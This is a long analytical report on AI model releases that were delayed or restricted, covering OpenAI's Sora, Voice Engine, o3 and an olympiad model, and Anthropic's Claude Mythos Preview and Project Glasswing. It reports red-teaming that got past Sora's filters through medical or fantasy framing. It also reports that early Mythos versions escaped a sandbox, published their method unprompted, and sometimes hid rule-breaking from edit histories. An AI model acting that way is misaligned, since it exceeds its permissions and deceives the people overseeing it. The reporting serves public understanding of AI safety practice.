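In December, OpenAI launched a new version of Sora called Sora Turbo. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) describes it as "significantly faster" than the version the company had previewed. The Information had reported in September that OpenAI was training a new version to make longer and better clips more quickly. Days before the launch, the publication wrote that the updated Sora was probably the result of that work.

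The ten months therefore don't measure how long OpenAI held back any single model. OpenAI had a working model by 15 February but never put that version on general release. If Sora Turbo was the model still in training in September, OpenAI held it for at most about three months while testing it.

The new version was also more limited in clip length. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI signals imminent release of its Sora video generator*, Chad Nelson of OpenAI told an audience in London shortly before the launch that Sora would make clips of up to a minute. Subscribers could make clips of up to 20 seconds when it launched.

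### What the testers did

Red teamers first tried Sora early in 2024, without the safeguards OpenAI planned for the product. The main round of testing ran from September into December. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that red teamers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generations from successive versions.

Testers found that Sora's safeguards against sexual content worked less well when a request had a medical, science fiction or fantasy setting. They could also build on the most worrying clip that the filters let through to make something worse, which no single request would have produced. The safeguards on Sora's editing tools and picture uploads also had gaps. OpenAI used the results to adjust its filters and lists of blocked words.

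OpenAI also measured some of the filters. In a test on about 500 artificial examples, the filter for deceptive election videos caught 98 per cent of those it should have caught, and about one in nine of the examples it flagged was harmless. OpenAI tested another filter, for detecting children, on nearly 5,000 images. It missed 34 of 1,589 realistic pictures of children and wrongly flagged 366 other images, mostly of cartoon or other fictitious children, which OpenAI allowed. These are good scores, but OpenAI chose the examples, and a determined user can keep rewording a request until something gets through.

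More than 300 artists and other early users in over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests to Sora over nine months. Some told OpenAI that the visible watermark got in the way of their work, so it let paying users download clips without one. Every clip still carried hidden data identifying it as Sora's.

At launch, OpenAI limited Sora to users aged 18 or over. Only a small group could upload pictures of real people, and nobody could upload pictures of minors. OpenAI also rewrote requests to remove the names of public figures and to avoid imitating living artists. It could relax or tighten these limits later because Sora ran on OpenAI's servers.

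### Why it took so long

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, explained the delay in a question session on Reddit before the launch. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Sora doesn’t feel like the game-changer it was supposed to be*, he said the company needed to perfect the model, get safety and impersonation right, and increase its computing capacity.

There is good evidence that the model was not ready and cost too much to run. Murati said in March that Sora was "much, much more expensive" than DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, because the company had focused on ability first and would only now work on cost. The Decoder reported that Bill Peebles, another of Sora's researchers, said users could "definitely" get a snack while they waited for their video.

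The Information later reported how long Sora took to generate video, though accounts of its report differ. Digital Trends gives up to ten minutes for a one-minute clip, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's video AI Sora reportedly gets an upgrade* gives more than ten. Customers might be less willing to wait that long if most clips were unusable. The film-maker Patrick Cederberg had to generate hundreds to get one he could use, because characters and objects kept changing. At ten minutes each, 200 clips made one after another would take more than 33 hours.

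Computing power was still a constraint in December, even with the faster model. OpenAI stopped accepting new sign-ups within hours of the launch. The reviewer Marques Brownlee waited several minutes for a 20-second clip at the highest resolution. The $20 monthly subscription allowed up to 50 low-resolution videos a month, and OpenAI said it was still working to make the technology affordable for everyone.

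It is harder to judge how much safety work contributed to the delay, because OpenAI did it alongside the rest of the development. Red teamers began testing the product only in September, when OpenAI was reportedly still training the new version, so there is no sign that OpenAI had a finished product over the summer and was waiting for their approval. The testing did affect what OpenAI released, and the company might have launched a few weeks sooner without it. OpenAI held back one feature, rather than the whole product, because it had not yet solved the risk of fake videos of real people.

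OpenAI also considered the US election in November. Asked whether she would be comfortable releasing Sora before the vote, Murati said the company would release nothing it did not "feel confident on" in how it might affect elections (Hetzner 2024, *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern*). OpenAI launched Sora about five weeks after polling day. That timing fits a decision to wait, but Sora would probably have missed the election anyway if the new version was still in training in September.

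OpenAI also told CNBC that month that Sora was still in research because of continuing discussions with policymakers. The Information's unnamed source said the company was retraining a slow model. Both accounts may be true, but the trouble at the launch fits the source's account better. It is also easier for a company to say that it is consulting governments than to say that its famous demonstration doesn't yet work well enough to sell.

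### The artists' leak

On 26 November, some of the early testers opened Sora to the public through a page on Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, where visitors could type a request and get a clip of up to ten seconds. *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the group accused OpenAI of using them for "art washing", or persuading the world that Sora was good for artists. They objected that OpenAI had to approve everything they published. They also complained that hundreds of artists had tested the model and found its faults for almost no pay, according to *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (The Decoder, 2024). OpenAI answered that taking part was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback.

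The artists' page passed each request to OpenAI's servers using a tester's credentials. Because the artists did not have the model's weights, OpenAI could end the leak by cutting off access, which it did after about three hours, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers*. It also suspended all the other early users. Stability AI could not end the leak of Stable Diffusion's weights this way in 2022.

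The developer Tibor Blaho examined the page's code and concluded that it probably used the "turbo" version. OpenAI released Sora Turbo 13 days later. The company was evidently already close to launching it, and nothing indicates that the leak changed the date.

### The rivals that got there first

By the time ChatGPT subscribers could use Sora, many other video generators were available. The dates below are when reports or the artists' letter listed each model, so the models came out earlier.

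| Listed by | Model or developer | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Kling, Vidu, Jimeng AI and MiniMax, all from China | Closed |
| Autumn 2024 | Two new models from the US company Runway | Closed |
| October 2024 | Luma | Closed |
| 26 November 2024 | CogVideoX, Mochi 1, LTX Video and Pyramid Flow | Open |
| December 2024 | Adobe's Firefly | Closed |

The artists recommended the four open models in their protest letter, while conceding that many artists lacked the technical skill to run them.

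It is less clear which of these models matched Sora. Digital Trends thought many of its rivals made better clips in less time than OpenAI had promised. In October 2024 Digital Watch's *Sora co-lead Tim Brooks joins Google* described Sora as behind Luma and Runway, at least in speed. But independent testers could not run the February model, and OpenAI chose which sample clips to show, though the clips were unedited. If any rival matched that model before Sora's release in December, the lag from release was negative, as it was for Google's LaMDA.

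Whatever the exact order, OpenAI lost most of its apparent lead while competitors had no access to the model. They could watch its published clips but could not prompt it, so they probably learned little by distillation. Most must have used their own data and chips.

### What the early announcement gained and lost

OpenAI said it showed Sora early to get feedback from outsiders and to give the public an idea of what was coming. The early demonstration did give people notice, unlike Anthropic's silence about its first chatbot in 2022. Futurism reported that the actor and film-maker Tyler Perry paused an $800 million expansion of his Atlanta studio after seeing what Sora could do. Policymakers had ten months to think about convincing fake video before OpenAI sold a tool to make it, although other companies' tools reached the public sooner.

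The feedback from artists was useful too, but OpenAI could have gotten most of it privately. The announcement's main commercial benefit was attention. Several investors told The Information in February that the clips were worrying news for video start-ups, which had already raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Such worry could have made it harder for those companies to raise more. It may have eased by September, because OpenAI still wasn't selling Sora. By then, the film studio Lionsgate had agreed to a partnership with the video start-up Runway.

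The Decoder's *Google DeepMind hires key OpenAI Sora researcher for 'world simulator' project* says the February clips put pressure on competitors. The clips also showed that a model could keep a scene consistent for up to a minute, and OpenAI published an outline of its method, though Murati would not give details of the training data. Some rivals may have moved faster as a result. Others were well advanced before February, and it isn't possible to tell from the launch dates how much Sora influenced each rival.

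Brooks left for Google in October 2024, after nearly two years on the project. There is no evidence that he left because of the delay in releasing Sora, though the inventors of Google's chatbot had left Google when it would not release their work.

The early clips also set a standard that the product did not meet. Reviewers in December saw legs change places and a gymnast's head and limbs swap mid-tumble. OpenAI had acknowledged such faults in February, but people remembered the best clips. Investors had thought the February model might ruin its competitors, but when OpenAI later introduced a successor, Sora 2, it compared the February model to GPT-1, the predecessor of GPT-2.

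### Closure in 2026

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who cited the company's need to focus and growing demand for computing. Sora's researchers would keep working on simulating the physical world, now to help develop robots. The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI planned to end software developers' access on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

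The public could use Sora for about sixteen and a half months before it closed. By then it was behind competing models, according to industry sources cited by The Verge. The cost of computing, which had helped delay Sora's release, also contributed to its closure. Sam Gregory of Witness, a non-profit that campaigns against deceptive AI, did not miss Sora but was angry that companies seem to change course for business reasons and not because of harm.

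### Voice Engine, held back for longer

Six weeks after showing Sora, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), published on 29 March, said the company would not release the model widely for now because people might misuse it, particularly in an election year. Two months earlier, thousands of voters in New Hampshire had received automated calls that faked President Biden's voice.

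Voice Engine was a much clearer case of withholding than Sora. OpenAI had developed it in late 2022 and called it a small model, so neither unfinished work nor a shortage of chips explains the decision. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model had powered ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023, but only in voices based on recordings of professional actors. OpenAI withheld the ability to copy any voice the user chose.

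A few partners could copy a person's voice if that person consented and listeners knew the voice was artificial. One was a health institute in Rhode Island, whose doctors recreated the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour from a video she had made for a school project. OpenAI said any wide release should include a check that speakers had agreed to have their voices copied, and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to imitate.

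Fortune (2024) pointed out that start-ups were already selling voice cloning, so people who wanted it could get it even if OpenAI held back its own tool. As with GPT-2, holding back could prevent only the extra harm from one more supplier, though OpenAI might have been an important supplier because ChatGPT had an enormous audience.

The restriction outlasted the 2024 election, which suggests the vote was never the main reason for it. In October 2026 OpenAI still let only "eligible customers" copy a voice from a recording, and they had to apply through its sales team and supply a recording of the speaker reading a statement of consent. Its guide to the service refers to newer models and does not mention Voice Engine, so the restriction now covers voice copying itself rather than one model. Any software developer with an account can instead create an invented voice by describing it in words,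 without a recording.

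## o3: four months from announcement to release

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024, eleven days after it put Sora on sale, and released it on 16 April 2025. The gap of 117 days was much shorter than Sora's ten months, but OpenAI again sold a different model from the one it had shown.

A reasoning model works through a problem at length in writing before it answers. OpenAI trains these models by reinforcement learning, rewarding good results, and released its first, o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning models tend to do better when they work longer on a question or try it more times, so the same model can look much stronger or weaker depending on how much someone spends to run it.

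### A release date, a cancellation and a reversal

OpenAI presented o3 on the last of twelve days of online announcements. Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, was a little disappointed by the event's title, "Early evals for OpenAI o3", which suggested that he would not get to try the model. OpenAI showed o3 scoring 96.7 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, against 83.3 for o1, and 87.7 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions, against 78 for o1. Sam Altman said OpenAI planned to launch o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper version, around the end of January and "full o3 shortly after that".

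The company also invited safety researchers to apply by 10 January for early access. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* asked them to build new tests or demonstrate serious harms that widely used models could not yet cause. It said this would not replace formal safety testing. Under its *Early Access Terms* (2024), researchers could use the models only for safety research, and OpenAI could review their prompts and the models' outputs. OpenAI opened o3-mini to testers first, with o3 to follow.

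OpenAI released o3-mini in late January, as planned. But on 12 February, Altman announced that OpenAI would "no longer ship o3 as a standalone model" and would build it into GPT-5 instead (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said GPT-5 was months away. On 4 April, he announced a "change of plans" and said o3 would come out after all, probably in a couple of weeks.

o3 came out 12 days later for software developers and most paying ChatGPT users. Free users could try only o4-mini, a smaller new model. Some customers had already used a version of o3 in deep research, a tool OpenAI launched in February to compile reports from the web, but they couldn't select the model on its own.

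### The puzzles

The clearest comparison between the two versions of o3 comes from ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI-1 test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. People usually find this easy, but GPT-4o had scored only 5 per cent.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported the preview's results on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize keeps private. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) later reported results for the released model.

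| Version and setting | Puzzles solved, per cent | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, cheaper setting | 76 | $27 |
| Preview, expensive setting | 88 | $4,560 |
| Released o3, low | 41 | Not given for this test |
| Released o3, medium | 53 | Not given for this test |

At the medium setting, the released o3 failed to answer seven puzzles, which ARC Prize marked wrong. Solving all seven would have raised its score to only 60 per cent. At the high setting, it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82 per cent of those right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because o3 had answered too few puzzles. The puzzles it answered also tended to be easier, so the 82 per cent figure probably overstates its ability.

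OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 and the preview were different models. It had adapted the released model for chat and other products, added the ability to work with images, and allowed it less computing power for each answer. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75 per cent of the test's public training puzzles, but had not directly trained the released model on them. The released model's lower scores may therefore partly reflect less practice at this kind of puzzle. ARC Prize had not tested a version of the preview without that training in December, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the computing power.

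### 1,024 attempts

At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested the preview with six attempts at each puzzle in the cheaper setting and 1,024 in the expensive one. The preview produced 33.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in the cheaper setting and 5.7 billion in the expensive one. Both totals work out at about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the expensive setting used more tokens because o3 made about 170 times as many attempts, not because each attempt was longer.

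Repeated attempts help when a model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. If a model answers a puzzle correctly 30 per cent of the time and otherwise gives one of dozens of different wrong answers, a single attempt will probably be wrong, but the most common answer from a thousand attempts will almost certainly be right. This fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. ARC Prize did not know how o3 chose among its attempts, but guessed that a second model probably evaluated its reasoning.

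The estimated cost changed several times because o3 had no price when OpenAI showed it. On the day of the announcement, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) reported a cost of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles in the cheaper setting, or about $17 each. In March 2025, Data Phoenix reported an estimate of around $200, based on the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro. The figures in the table date from December 2025, when ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer.

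By those figures, the expensive setting cost about $453,000 more for the 100 puzzles and solved 12 more, or about $38,000 for each extra solution. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. A company can easily justify spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on a demonstration that the whole industry will watch, but it can't spend even $27 on one question from a customer who pays $20 a month. ARC Prize gave costs for the released o3 only on a harder test, ARC-AGI-2, where the model cost $1.22 to $2.52 per puzzle and solved fewer than 3 per cent. The puzzles differ, so the comparison is rough, but the released model clearly ran on a much smaller budget.

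All of this was public. The chart at OpenAI's event plotted scores against computing power, and ARC Prize published the number of attempts the same day, along with OpenAI's disclosure about the training puzzles. A careful reader could have worked out in December that customers would not get the model that scored 88 per cent, but the headline score was for a way of running o3 that almost nobody could afford.

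### FrontierMath

OpenAI's mathematics claim was harder to check. FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished problems that Epoch AI created with professional mathematicians. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December that o3 had solved 25.2 per cent of them, when the previous best was 2 per cent. On 18 April, two days after the release, Epoch AI reported that o3 had solved about 10 per cent in its own test. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) points out that OpenAI had tested a pre-release version and that the set of problems had since changed.

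Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, noted that OpenAI had given two scores when it announced o3 in December, one of 10 per cent or less and another of at least 25 per cent. Epoch AI did not know what the higher score meant, but Glazer suggested some combination of extreme computing power, extra tools and voting among many answers. The April result was close to the lower December score, which was evidently the better guide to the released model's performance.

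OpenAI had also paid for the test, a fact that became widely known only on the day o3 was announced. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 questions, and had the solutions to all but 50. This does not mean that OpenAI trained o3 on them, but it had measured the score itself, on a model that others could not test, using questions whose answers it mostly had. Fortune (2025) advised readers to look very closely at whatever OpenAI released. Even an honest score was hard for outsiders to interpret. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* says that without seeing the problems, the only way to understand a new model's score was to wait for its release and try it.

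The FrontierMath scores of 25 and 10 per cent are less exact than they seemed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems.

### Days of testing

On 11 April 2025, five days before o3's release, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers just days to evaluate its latest models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* relayed that one person testing o3 called the haste "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster". Another source said the GPT-4 tests had revealed some dangerous capabilities only after two months.

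The report also criticised the tests themselves. Testers can fine-tune a model for a dangerous task, such as work on biological weapons, to find out how much harm a determined person could do with it. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says OpenAI had reportedly done this only with older, weaker models. A former technical employee objected that OpenAI tested intermediate checkpoints rather than the models it released.

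OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could reasonably explain part of the change. A program can put thousands of known dangerous questions to a model overnight, but it is much less useful for finding an ability that nobody thought to test for, which is presumably why some of GPT-4's abilities went unnoticed for two months.

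OpenAI did substantial safety work on o3. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2025) said it had completely rebuilt its safety training data and called the testing programme its most rigorous to date. It had also trained a separate model to monitor for conversations about biological threats, and in a red-teaming exercise this model flagged about 99 per cent of them. OpenAI concluded that o3 was below its "High" risk threshold for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It did not say how long this work took.

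If the *Financial Times* was right, testing the nearly finished o3 took only a few of the 117 days between announcement and release. The researchers who applied in December may have had more time, but with an earlier version. OpenAI had used its call for testers to explain what would happen before the release, but there is no sign that it was holding back a finished o3 while it waited for their results.

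### Cost and the plan for GPT-5

The change of plan explains more of the delay. For 51 days, from 12 February to 4 April, OpenAI's stated plan was not to sell o3 separately. In December it had promised to release o3 shortly after o3-mini, so without the February decision it might have done so in February or March.

Altman's explanation in April was mostly about GPT-5. He said that combining everything in one system had proved harder than expected, and that OpenAI now thought it could make GPT-5 much better than originally planned. OpenAI also wanted enough computing capacity for "unprecedented demand". TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5 is on hold as OpenAI changes plans* connected the concern about capacity to recent outages, which happened when millions of people signed up to try ChatGPT's new image generator. Releasing o3 gave customers something new while they waited for GPT-5.

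Cost was probably the other main cause of the delay. OpenAI said at launch that o3 outperformed o1 at the same cost and speed. The version of the preview that had impressed people cost far more to run, so OpenAI had to find one that was worth selling on an ordinary budget. Altman also said that o3 had improved a good deal since the preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans GPT-5 release in "a few months"*. That may be true of its general usefulness, even though its puzzle scores were lower.

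Cost and planning are hard to separate as explanations for the delay. OpenAI may have decided in February to fold o3 into GPT-5 partly because o3 was still too expensive to sell alone, but Altman's public statements don't make this clear. Both explanations fit the dates better than caution does. For most of the period, OpenAI was still improving o3 and deciding how to sell it, so the delay was more like Sora's than GPT-2's.

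### DeepSeek's R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, exactly a month after OpenAI announced o3. The release caused a sensation, and people often remember it as the moment an open model caught up with OpenAI.

R1 matched o1 but scored well below the o3 preview. DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI had offered developers on 17 December. On AIME 2024, the competition OpenAI had used in its o3 presentation, DeepSeek reported 79.8 per cent for R1 and 79.2 for o1, while the o3 preview had scored 96.7. On the PhD-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, a little below o1 and 16 points below the preview. Windows Central wrote that DeepSeek's models beat OpenAI's latest reasoning model on many tests, but that could only be true of the latest model on sale.

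The open-weight R1 matched the full o1 about six and a half weeks after OpenAI released it on 5 December. OpenAI had already shown o3, a considerably better model, but anybody who compared R1 with OpenAI's products would have thought the lead had almost gone. However, o3 was unfinished as a product and extremely expensive to run at full strength.

The o3 announcement can't have helped DeepSeek much in building R1. DeepSeek released a preview of R1 before OpenAI showed o3, and Willison listed similar models from Google and Alibaba's Qwen team. If OpenAI proved to these companies that reasoning models worked, it did so with o1-preview in September. DeepSeek also had no access to o3 in January, so if it distilled any OpenAI model for R1, it must have used an earlier one.

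The announcement may have been more useful to people planning the next generation of models. It showed that OpenAI had gone well beyond o1 within months, and that using a lot of computing power at answer time still improved results. A rival deciding whether to buy more chips for this kind of work would have wanted to know both. ARC Prize called for an open-source replication of o3 and published the preview's attempts at the grid puzzles for others to analyse. These could help researchers study the model's mistakes, but they were a poor substitute for access to it.

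xAI and Anthropic also gained ground before April with Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though both models ranked below o3 in Epoch AI's April mathematics results. Google came closer in March, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro and reported a score of 84 per cent on the science questions, less than four points below the o3 preview. Google had been working on reasoning models before December, so there is no good reason to credit OpenAI's announcement for this result.

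Competitors seem to have influenced OpenAI's timing more than its announcement influenced them. The *Financial Times*'s sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. R1 had no visible effect on the release of o3-mini, which came out soon afterwards but on the schedule Altman had given in December.

### The 2025 olympiad model

In July 2025 OpenAI announced another model that the public could not use. It had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists graded each proof for OpenAI, but nobody had independently confirmed the result when The Decoder (2025) reported it. In a post quoted by Willison, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei called the model experimental and said the company did not plan to release anything with this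 level of mathematical ability "for several months". Altman said "many months". A commenter on Redwood Research's blog inferred that the forthcoming GPT-5 might be significantly behind what OpenAI had internally. But the olympiad model was probably new, since Wei told Sequoia Capital, in *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, that the final push had taken only a couple of months. Google DeepMind announced its own gold-medal result two days after OpenAI, so withholding the model did not keep this ability unique to OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and its researcher Jerry Tworek later promised a "much better version" of the olympiad model in the coming months, The Decoder reported. OpenAI later credited GPT-5.2 Pro, which customers could use, with proving an open problem in statistics. This suggests that customers did eventually get comparable mathematical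 ability, but it does not establish that GPT-5.2 Pro descended from the olympiad model. By 2026 OpenAI was again publishing mathematics from a model it had not released.

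## Claude Mythos Preview: restricted to selected organisations in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, on 7 April 2026. Unlike OpenAI, which had presented o3 as a coming product, Anthropic said in the announcement, *Project Glasswing*, that it did not plan to make the model generally available. About 50 organisations would use it to find and fix security flaws in important software before attackers could get a similar model. Anthropic released a successor 63 days later, with safeguards meant to block anything that looked like hacking.

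| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives selected organisations access |
| May | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equals the model's April result on a UK government hacking test |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted users |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both models after the US imposes export controls |
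| 1 July | Public access to Fable 5 resumes |

### Six weeks of internal use

In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic wrote that early signs in training had pointed to a very capable model. Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own systems, so for the first time it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, 42 days before the announcement, and Anthropic kept training the model after that.

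Some early versions misbehaved. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a closed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, early versions broke a rule and then hid the evidence, for example by keeping a change out of a project's edit history. Anthropic saw no clear case of this in the final version. Restricting access keeps a model away from malicious customers, but it does not protect against misbehaviour on the developer's own computers.

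Anthropic's staff also used Mythos Preview for AI research, and this kind of internal use might lengthen a developer's lead. In the first weeks, several people reported that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic checked, the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan a person had specified. Anthropic estimated that the boost to its staff's work would have to be roughly ten times larger to double its overall rate of progress. If that estimate is right, six weeks of private use can't have put Anthropic much further ahead.

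### What the model could do

Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities (mistakes in software that an attacker can take advantage of) that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had contained one of them for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

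Mythos Preview was clearly better at reproducing and exploiting software vulnerabilities than Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities from short descriptions, it scored 83 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 67. Anthropic also asked both models to write exploits based on a set of crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview exploited four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably. The Firefox test was easier than a real attack because it left out some of the browser's defences, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs.

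In outside tests, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, though nobody was defending the network. It failed a simulated attack on an industrial control system and found no new way to break out of an isolated computer that was properly configured and updated. Anthropic concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help. That would make it useful to criminals, since many organisations have poor security.

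### A decision that Anthropic's policy did not require

Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties releases to safety measures, did not require the restriction. The policy deals with catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and AI systems that greatly accelerate research. Anthropic judged these risks low for Mythos Preview and thought the danger from new biological weapons would have stayed low even after a general release.

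Anthropic had rewritten the policy in February 2026, the month its staff started using the model. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change reduces the risk, which Bostrom had raised, that a careful developer loses its lead by pausing. But the pledge no longer applies in a close race, when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

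The change concerned pausing development, whereas Anthropic only limited who could use Mythos Preview and never paused its development. Still, the two decisions are consistent. In April Anthropic appeared to have a lead in hacking ability, so it could more easily keep the model from most customers. By June the lead had shrunk and Anthropic was selling a model of the same class. Anthropic attributed the June release to better safeguards, but the dates fit both that explanation and the smaller lead.

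### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. It named 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Many had already been using the model for several weeks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Rivals were not all excluded, since Google develops competing models, but the terms allowed only security work.

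Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits to spend on the model. Once these ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, the credits would buy at most 800 billion output tokens. The $100 million is a retail value, and the credits would have cost Anthropic less than that to provide. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to organisations that support open-source software.

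Automated monitors watched for misuse, such as attempts to write computer worms, but did not block anything. Defenders often need to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, so a filter that stopped attackers would also have stopped defenders. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its choice of participants to prevent misuse. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and health care, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

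### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Even after defenders find a vulnerability, attackers who also find it can exploit it until users install a patch. Before that, someone has to confirm that the vulnerability is real and report it to the software's maintainers, who have to write the patch. Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws, and users have installed patches for 100 by the time attackers get an equally good model. The head start has protected users against those 100 flaws, but attackers can still look for the other 900.

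Publishing a patch can temporarily increase the danger, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. The software industry therefore usually keeps a flaw secret until 90 days after its discovery or about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever comes first. Under this convention, a flaw found on 7 April could have stayed unpatched until 6 July. Anthropic had released Fable 5 by then. The restriction lasted 63 days, less than the 90 days maintainers normally get to fix a single flaw.

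Organisations that control their own software did best. In a progress report on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks included more than five times its usual number of patches in one release. Anthropic did not say how many flaws its partners had fixed in total, which would be the most direct measure of what the restriction achieved.

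### The open-source backlog

Anthropic's record in open-source software is public and much less impressive. The volunteers who maintain many of these programs were already receiving large numbers of poor bug reports written with AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only patched flaws, so it is a poor guide to how long the other 455 will take.

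The backlog of unpatched flaws of all severities grew. Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws on 22 May, of which maintainers had patched 97, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. On 2 November the dashboard listed 5,087 reported flaws, of which 629 had been patched (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The share patched doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number of reported flaws still unpatched tripled to almost 4,500.

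Maintainers were one bottleneck, and reporting flaws to them was another. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of them on to maintainers. It had also sent maintainers 3,225 flaws that the firms had not checked. The November figures cover every Claude model and go back to November 2025, so some of the patches fix flaws that Mythos Preview did not find. Users may also not have installed the patches that were published.

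Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, thinks even these figures make Anthropic's results look better than they are. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's detailed list of individual flaws. The dashboard showed 421 flaws as patched, while the list showed only 202. Among flaws with ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. The maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data, had received five reports from Mythos Preview. One was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were wrong.

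By November the detailed list contained 217 fixes, while 1,654 findings had turned out to be duplicates, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The trade press, including Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), picked up the low number of fixes. The 217 fixes are less than 1 per cent of all 37,966 candidate flaws, but most of the candidates had not been reported to maintainers, who therefore couldn't fix them. The share of reported flaws that were fixed, 12 per cent, is a fairer measure of the maintainers' response, though it is still low after seven months.

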